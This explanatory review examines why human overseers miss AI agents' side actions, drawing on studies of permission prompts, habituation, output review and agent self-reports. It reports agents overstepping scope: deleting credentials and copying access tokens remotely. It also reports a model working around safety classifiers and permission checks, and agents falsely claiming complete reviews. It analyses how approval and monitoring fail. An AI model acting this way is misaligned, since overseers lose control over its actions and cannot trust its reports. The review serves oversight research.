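# Why human overseers miss AI agents that complete assigned work while doing something else

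## What does an overseer have to notice, and when?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Because an agent can take actions as well as answer questions, it can do harm that nobody intended. The usual safeguard is a person who watches over it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its workings, its output or the setting in which it is used require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Researchers had studied how well people do this job in aviation and nuclear power for decades before AI agents existed.

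Suppose a firm asks an agent to reconcile its expense records by matching every card payment to a receipt and correcting the ledger where they differ. The agent does this without error, but during the same run it emails the firm's customer list to an address outside the company. The finance manager who assigned the job opens the ledger, sees that it balances, and moves on.

The reconciliation is the *assigned task*, the work the firm asked for and on which it judges the agent. The email is a *side action*, something the agent does during the assigned task that nobody asked for and the overseer would object to. The *overseer* is the person responsible for noticing and stopping what the agent should not do. Here the overseer is the finance manager, who is also the agent's user. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles, and one person can hold both.

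### Side actions and mistakes

If the agent had matched a hotel bill to the wrong trip, the manager could have found that mistake in the assigned task by comparing the ledger with the receipts. The email leaves no trace in the ledger, so even the most thorough check of the reconciliation would not reveal it.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, describe this as the difference between capability and authorisation. They gave four coding agents harmless software chores and counted the runs that went beyond the request. In one chore, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one holds the only copy of some live credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials too, and the task still counted as done because the rubbish was gone. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark that builds on this work, points out that test suites that score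 only task completion count such runs as successes.

Whether something is a side action depends on what the user authorised, and users rarely spell that out. Qu and colleagues define an action as out of scope if the prompt authorises it neither explicitly nor implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place the researchers had listed as sensitive. When authorisation is implicit, the agent has to infer what it may do. When the researchers removed the passage stating what the agent was free to touch, and left the rest of the prompt identical, the share of out-of-scope runs by the agent Claude Code rose from 0% to 17.1%. The overseer has to infer the boundary too. If the outside address belongs to the firm's auditors, and they had asked for the list, the email may be legitimate.

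Some mistakes in the assigned task also get past a check of the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent in a computational biology laboratory that had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the figures fell within the scientists' tolerance, and the team found the fault only when it retraced the procedure. This is a *silent defect*, a fault in finished work that the available checks do not reveal. A better check of the same work can still expose a silent defect, but an overseer has to look elsewhere to find the email.

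### Unrequested and concealed actions

The agent may not have hidden the unrequested email or meant any harm by it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses "overeagerness" for surprising and sometimes reckless actions that go beyond what a reasonable user would expect but still serve the user's goal. The paper distinguishes overeagerness from scheming and sabotage, in which the agent pursues goals that diverge from the user's. In one of its examples, taken from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job. The user had asked only that the job stay alive.

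An agent can work toward the user's goal and still misreport what it did. When Anthropic monitored internal use of its model Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised.

A side action is *concealed* if the agent deliberately keeps it from the overseer or misdescribes it. In the expense case, the agent might report at the end that it emailed the customer list to a particular address, which would make the email unrequested but open. If the agent instead leaves the email out, an overseer who reads only the summary cannot tell whether it did so to hide the email or just to keep the summary short. The overseer is missing the same information either way, so the limits of human attention matter in both cases.

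### The four positions of an overseer

An overseer can approve each step before it happens, watch the agent live, review the finished work, or read the logs afterwards.

Approving each step gives the manager the best chance of preventing the harm, because the agent stops and asks before it sends the email. But the approval prompt shows one proposed action and little of what led up to it, so a request to send an attachment may look like routine correspondence about an invoice. Approval also covers only the steps at which the product stops to ask. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT, it promised that the system would request permission before "actions of consequence", which leaves open what counts as one. Passi and Singh note that a confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

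Products that stop to ask seem to overstep less. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, went out of scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model. Three more permissive products did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. These figures don't show how often people refuse when an agent asks to continue.

A manager who watches live sees the steps in order and can notice that the agent opened the customer database, which an expense job hardly needs, and then the mail program. But the manager has very little time to make this connection, because the email has usually been sent by the time it appears on the screen. Passi and Singh consider live monitoring even harder than auditing afterwards, because the overseer has to interpret the same amount of detail while the agent keeps working and changing its plan.

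The manager can review the finished ledger at leisure and learn whether the agent did the assigned task, but the ledger doesn't show what the agent did elsewhere.

The logs may record the whole run, including the email, but they are long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Even a patient reader often cannot tell from such records why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. A manager who reads the log after the run can limit the damage but cannot prevent the disclosure.

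In practice, people seem to favour checking the finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all but one of whom used coding agents at least several times a week. The developers rarely watched their agents live, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They discussed reviewing the output more than any other form of oversight. "I don't care what it does in between," one of them said. Another developer, however, read and approved every line of code because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how it worked.

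The developers also took shortcuts in the review itself. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd. On unfamiliar subjects they tended to trust the agent; one had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after going through every line and deciding that they "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for finding faults in code. But the habits are poorly suited to catching side actions. The plan for the expense job would list the reconciliation and the test would check whether the totals agree, so the email would appear in neither.

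The developers put in much of their effort before the run, setting limits (such as a list of things the agent must never delete) and working out a plan with the agent. This preparation can prevent a side action, but someone still has to be watching in case it fails.

The study's sample is small and unusual. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, and most worked at well-resourced technology firms. For production software, they mostly gave agents small jobs that took a minute or less. The researchers suspect this is why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. The researchers did not measure how many faults these developers caught or missed. The interviews are good evidence of where such developers look, but much weaker evidence about overseeing agents that run for hours.

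### The detection chain

Catching a side action from any of the four positions takes five steps, called the *detection chain*. A system has to record the action, a display has to show it to the overseer, and the overseer has to look at the display, recognise the side action and act on it. Gaube and colleagues list similar preconditions: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to intervene by a means that is feasible at the time.

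Oversight can fail differently at each step. A log of typed commands omits the files a coding agent reads and edits with its built-in tools, so Qu and colleagues had to add another recording channel. Their verdicts would have missed any action that was not recorded. In the expense case, the mail server may record the message while the manager's screen shows only the ledger. Or the full log may be available on the screen, but the manager never opens it. A manager who sees the outside address may assume it belongs to the auditors. A manager who becomes suspicious may lack the authority to stop the agent, or may not want to delay the month's accounts.

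A worked example shows how these losses add up. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Let the chances of success at the five steps be 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, each given that the steps before it succeeded. The chance of a catch is their product:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.1512, or about 15%.

For 1,000 side actions the chain would run like this:

| Step | Chance of success, given the steps before | Side actions still in the chain | Lost at this step |
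|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| Show | 0.6 | 540 | 360 |
| Look | 0.5 | 270 | 270 |
| Recognise | 0.7 | 189 | 81 |
| Act | 0.8 | 151 | 38 |

Even the least reliable step here succeeds half the time, yet 849 of the 1,000 side actions go unnoticed. More than half of those are lost before anything reaches the manager's screen. If the manager recognised every side action they saw, the overall chance of noticing one would rise only from 15% to about 22%. If they instead looked at everything on display, it would rise to about 30%. Even if every other step were perfect, the chance would be only 50%, because the manager looks only half the time.

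### Hit rates, false alarms and thresholds

The *hit rate* is the share of real side actions that the overseer catches, 15% in the example. On its own, it is a poor measure of an overseer's skill, since a manager who halted every run would catch every side action but get no work out of the agent. Measuring skill also requires the *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that the overseer wrongly flags.

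The *base rate* is the share of reviewed cases that contain a side action, and it varies widely with the setting. Anthropic put the cases described above at fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) it monitored. Lim and Neo steered continuations of real coding sessions into situations that invite overreach. The behaviour they were looking for appeared in 1% to 94% of runs, depending on the situation and the model, and use of a colleague's credentials appeared in 1% to 6%. In *SNARE*, which also used scenarios built to elicit the behaviour, the overall rate was 19.51%. Such tests help to compare agents, but the rate in an overseer's daily work is probably closer to Anthropic's figure, even though that figure leaves out whatever the monitoring missed. The difference matters because reviewers tend to miss a larger share of side actions when they are rare.

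An overseer can have a low hit rate because they have trouble telling harmful cases from harmless ones, or because they need strong evidence before they raise the alarm. Signal detection theory, which began in research on the senses, separates these two causes. *Beyond detection rate*, an introduction to the theory for research on sustained attention, describes an observer who weighs the evidence in each case and answers "yes" when it exceeds a threshold, called the *criterion*. Harmless cases produce some misleading evidence, so the evidence from harmful and harmless cases overlaps. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two kinds of case lie for a given observer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same distinction to people who oversee AI, separating how well they can detect errors from how inclined they are to report them.

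In the simplest version of the theory, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. Take two managers who have the evidence in front of them and who each catch half of the side actions. The first wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases, which gives a d′ of about 2.05. The second wrongly flags 40%, for a d′ of about 0.25. The first can tell the cases apart well but has a high threshold. By lowering it, this manager could catch about 85% of side actions at the price of flagging 15% of harmless cases. For the second manager to catch 85%, the false alarm rate would have to rise to about 78%. This manager's trouble is poor sensitivity, and urging more caution would mostly produce more interruptions.

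*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust their threshold to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. If every halted run takes up the finance manager's morning and leads to an argument with the accounts team, while an email that slips through has no visible consequences that week, the manager has good reason to set a high threshold for halting runs.

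## How often do people stop a dangerous step when asked to approve it?

An overseer who approves each step can prevent harm only by refusing the harmful one. Users of coding agents make this decision many times a day, using a *permission prompt* that shows a command before the agent runs it and lets them allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people refuse clearly dangerous commands.

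### The Anthropic experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested the same commands on Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a *classifier*, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, decides in the user's place.

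The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

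If either the tester or the classifier could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers met the dangerous command late, or whether its timing was random. People who get through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, in which case the earlier prompts didn't cause all of the drop.

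### Habituation to prompts

Researchers who study computer security warnings have seen this kind of decline before. They call it *habituation*, which means that people respond less to something they see repeatedly. Someone who has dismissed a hundred harmless dialog boxes stops reading them, and the habit can carry over to a box they have never seen.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this carry-over in *The Fog of Warnings*, using a design close to Anthropic's. They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman as animated or photographic. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a small box showing their score. Most also saw one security warning, apparently triggered by a website. Some saw it after the first picture, before any score box had appeared, and others after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 boxes.

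One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score box. In the researchers' statistical model, about 25% of people would click through it after seeing no score boxes and about 46% after seeing 14, a 2.6-fold increase in the odds. Two other warnings looked quite different from the score box, and the earlier boxes made no detectable difference to whether people clicked through them.

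Tired people might also click faster, so the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These participants reacted no faster to the duck after 14 score boxes than after none. Vance and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to habituation rather than fatigue, though they say people may also have become more absorbed in the task.

By this account, a permission prompt is close to the worst case, because dangerous commands appear in the same box as routine ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Something similar may happen over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the early and late decisions of people who review agent-written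 code for open-source projects. Their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while they put less effort into comments. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period. Better agents could explain part of the rise, but not the drop in effort.

Habituation during the session explains only a small part of Anthropic's result, because even testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it about 83% of the time. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other work, or they may never have thought the prompts were worth reading.

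### Nothing to lose

The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a developer who could lose a company database might read more carefully. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, measured the effect of losing money for a wrong click. Their 1,236 online participants had to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those from an unknown sender. Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole sum if they accepted a message they should have refused.

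The share of wrong choices was 12 percentage points lower with the smaller reward than with no reward, and 14 points lower with the larger one. Practicing on 20 routine dialogs instead of one raised the share by 16 points when the dialog had no special feature to hold attention. The rewards therefore roughly offset the effect of habituation. If higher stakes helped Anthropic's testers by the same 14 points, they would have blocked about 28% of the dangerous commands, twice as many as they did. This estimate is rough, since losing 50 cents matters much less than losing a database. Busse and colleagues also made security the participants' main task, whereas an approval prompt interrupts a developer's work.

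Anthropic's safety systems flagged some sessions from May and June 2026 in which people were working on real projects, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved the steps themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the sample contains only flagged sessions, so the difference may come from the kind of work people did in each mode as much as from who approved the steps.

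### False alarms

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so the 89% could in principle come from a classifier that blocks almost everything.

Other figures make that explanation unlikely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, a higher miss rate than the 11% in the later experiment. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes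 changes to live systems themselves. The software developer Simon Willison accepted the case against constant prompts, but pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

For people, the false alarm rate has to come from usage data. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If nearly all permission prompts are harmless, the users' false alarm rate cannot be much above 3%. Combined with the testers' hit rate of 13.6%, this gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8, which means people have a limited ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. After 50 prompts, testers refused a dangerous command about 5% of the time, close to the 3% rate at which users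 refuse all prompts, so d′ drops to about 0.2. These estimates are rough because they combine different people doing different work.

In one part of Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day and approved or denied each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked these 59.6% of the time and approved 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required, which gives a false alarm rate of about 6% and a d′ of about 1.8.

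These participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which asked them to approve overreach, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Even so, their answers varied greatly with the action. Only 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people may have welcomed the call. Yan counted any action beyond the request as overreach, which is a looser standard than counting only clearly dangerous commands.

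Few studies of coding agents so far count both the misbehaviour that overseers miss and the harmless requests they wrongly flag. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, proposes one in which operators write down what they expect the agent to do before they approve a request. The study would record how often operators catch planted misbehaviour and how often they flag clean requests, but the poster gives no results.

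### A game with a much higher hit rate

People did far better in a browser game that asks players to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught about two thirds of them. A run lasts one minute, and scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* makes clear that the point of the game is to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

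The game's hit rate of about 66% and the experiment's 13.6% measure different things. Players knew threats were coming, and they lost points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command. Anthropic's testers were doing a coding job and had no reason to expect the one dangerous command they met among dozens of routine ones. Rarity by itself tends to lower the hit rate. The players had also chosen to play a security game, many of them after seeing it on a programmers' forum, and some may have played more than once.

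A difference in threshold alone could produce a gap of this size. An overseer with a d′ of 1 who expects trouble and is willing to wrongly block 28% of harmless commands will catch about 66% of the dangerous ones. If the same person will tolerate wrongly blocking only 1.8%, they will catch about 13.6%. These figures are an illustration rather than an estimate, because the game's author doesn't report an overall false alarm rate. But players did block a lot of harmless commands. For example, 45% refused a routine command that clears out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

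Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35% of the commands that reached outside the project, for instance to read stored passwords. This suggests that if Anthropic's commands were as plain as it says, most of its testers could probably have recognised the danger, and missed it mainly because they weren't looking for it.

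Some players also read the prompt but not the text around it. Nearly 65% approved one command even though the log directly above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside address. Players improved early in a run but missed more towards the end. The author suggests that they may have been rushing by then because time was running out, so a one-minute game is weak evidence about fatigue over a working day.

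### Plans and steps

In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Neither rate measures how careful people are. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts, which is more than users approve now. A user who rejects a plan may want the work done another way. Still, people clearly engage more with plans than with steps.

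According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give the approver the most information, but most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. The user may learn little about a command's effects from reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains.

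Users can judge a plan against what they want, which they know best, but to judge a command they need to know what it will do to a system they may not fully understand. Plans are also rarer, since one plan may cover an hour of work that produces dozens of prompts. Sending back a plan before the work begins is also less disruptive than halting the agent halfway through.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from 203 developers. The developers gave agents the least freedom in planning. When they interrupted an agent, 65% said it was because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close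 review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, but the difference is not statistically reliable.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the survey cannot show what caused the difference. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changed code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without a close look.

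This puts the scrutiny in the wrong place for side actions. In the expense example, the email to the outside address would appear only in the approval prompt, and the manager might approve it with one click after sending back the reconciliation plan twice. The prompt may not appear at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of those users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

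## Why does work that looks correct end the checking?

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly ignored an agent's steps and checked the finished work. A reviewer of finished work has more time than someone answering a permission prompt, and has a result to test. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people use these advantages when an agent's code passes the available tests but is wrong.

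### Seventy-one silent defects

The researchers analysed sessions from 36 people with at least basic Python skills, who each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed visibly, with built-in checks that did not pass and a comment that named the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass the built-in checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

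In one task, the agent had to add up each member's approved charges and subtract refunds. The defective code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero instead of zero.

One silent-defect case had no usable result. In the other 71, participants fixed 28 defects, or 39%. In 65 cases they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 40 they examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code. The other 43 cases ended as follows:

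| Where the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check of a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant did not recognise | 5 |
| Defect recognised but not fixed | 4 |

Only six of the 43 misses came from people who did no extra checking. More than half came from people who checked, but too generally to find the fault. One participant said of the built-in checks and some test cases, "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another asked the agent to handle edge cases, which left the agent to decide what might go wrong. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, ran that test, and saw the code fail.

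The 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants caught the missing refunds in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 caught a defect that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

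### Confidence and effort

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, they were barely more confident when they had fixed the defect (4.30 on average) than when they had missed it (4.12). A manager would therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

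Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into repairs rather than checking. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps reading or thinking. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. People seem to have some sense of when they have checked less than usual, even though their confidence in the result hardly changes.

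In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true at a given point in a program. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgements of both kinds. If each judgement was a simple yes or no, these figures correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. Adding plain-language explanations did not help overall.

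### After a failure

A visible failure may make people check the next piece of work more carefully, but the effect seems to fade fast. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. This would fit automation complacency, in which people check a system too little because it has been reliable.

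The evidence for this drop is thin, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 from six others, so a few weak programmers in the smaller group could explain much of the gap. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Across all task orders, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

Participants improved more clearly between the two rounds. After the first three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made an extra check in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but in the second round more of those checks produced evidence of the defect, and participants recognised it more often. One participant had been sure of all three solutions and said that learning one was wrong "made me think there might be a trap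 in the questions".

Practice could explain part of this improvement, but the kind of feedback may matter too. Someone who sees the built-in checks catch an error may trust those checks more, while someone who learns that approved work was wrong has a reason to doubt them. Outside a laboratory, reviewers seldom find out soon after approving work that it was wrong.

### Searching without finding anything wrong

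People can also become more confident in a wrong answer by researching it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom judge answers that GPT-4, a 2023 model, gave to 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read the model's answer, revised their estimate, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

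After the research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. They ended up with the right answer about 74% of the time, while the model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting its every answer. Half of the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer, but these brought no overall improvement.

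Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Some of that rise may have been reasonable. A search that turns up no fault is evidence that the work is sound, but how strong the evidence is depends on whether the search would have exposed a fault. Let *p* be the probability that the work is sound before the check, and *s* the chance that the check exposes a fault if there is one. If the check never raises a false alarm, the probability that the work is sound after a clean result is

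p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

If *p* is 0.75, the model's actual accuracy, a check that would expose 80% of faults but finds none raises the probability that the answer is correct to about 94%. A check that would expose 20% raises it to 79%, and one that could expose none leaves it at 75%. The freelancers had little basis for judging how good their searches were. When the model was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

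Passing a test is evidence only that finished work lacks the faults the test could have revealed, but people who see the work pass tend to feel confident about all of it.

### From silent defects to side actions

The participants in these experiments were looking for wrong answers and faulty code. None of the experiments included a side action, so applying their results to side actions is an inference.

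A silent defect breaks a stated requirement. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could reopen the task brief at any time, and one who tested every requirement carefully enough could have found all six defects. The brief for the expense job in the earlier example would mention receipts, payments and the ledger, but it would give the finance manager no reason to ask whether the agent had emailed the customer list to anyone. Comparing the ledger with the receipts might expose most mismatched payments, but even a perfect comparison could not reveal the email.

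If reviewers find faults mainly by working from the requirements, they should catch fewer side actions than silent defects when reviewing finished work. The 39% would then be too optimistic for side actions, even for reviewers as attentive as these participants.

The comparison could go the other way if the reviewer reads the logs, because an email that sends customer data to an unknown address is much easier to recognise as wrong than the defect that merged neighbouring classes. That defect was a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than", and a programmer can look straight at such a sign without seeing the problem. The manager still has to notice the email, though, and people absorbed in one task can miss something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

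### A better display of the agent's steps

One possible remedy is to show reviewers how the agent reached its result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, a written log of its actions and screenshots.

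In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent estimated the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed a log entry that listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held two.

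For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was used with different tasks, so these figures are only loosely comparable. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step badly, and an outline of the plan doesn't show that mistake.

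The third study compared the existing display with a new one that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant log entries and screenshots. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size.

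The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which they had wrongly rejected with the old display.

Their confidence changed more. On a seven-point scale, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at an average of 3.64 with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. For people who accepted a right answer, the averages were 5.05 with the old display and 4.71 with the new one. People using the old display were therefore less sure when the answer they accepted was wrong, a warning sign that disappeared with the new display. These averages come from few judgements, and the true effect on confidence could be close to zero.

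The new display put a green tick beside each requirement recorded as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly logged as met still got a tick. They suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. A list of requirements is also unlikely to help reviewers notice side actions, because it directs their attention to the assigned task. The list of assumptions could help more, since it covers choices the user never specified, but it would have to include everything the agent did beyond the request.

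### The agent's own report

The quickest way to learn what an agent has done is to read its closing summary. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such summaries with records of what the agents had opened. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to take in, and the researchers asked the agent in the prompt to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as covered if the agent had received at least one line unique to that file.

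Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. An AI model then compared each report with the record of files and sorted these incomplete runs by what the agent had told the user:

| What the report said about an incomplete review | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have covered everything | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
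| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Reports were misleading in about 80% of the incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model). More than half of all runs ended in a misleading report.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

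These rates don't show how often agents overclaim in everyday work, because they come from only five jobs, which Smyth and colleagues designed to demand thorough reading after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Overclaiming, where an agent reports work it didn't do, also differs from leaving out a side action, and the study didn't test how often agents mention their side actions. It does show that a report can differ from the agent's own record even when nobody has told the agent to deceive, so a summary that mentions no side action is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

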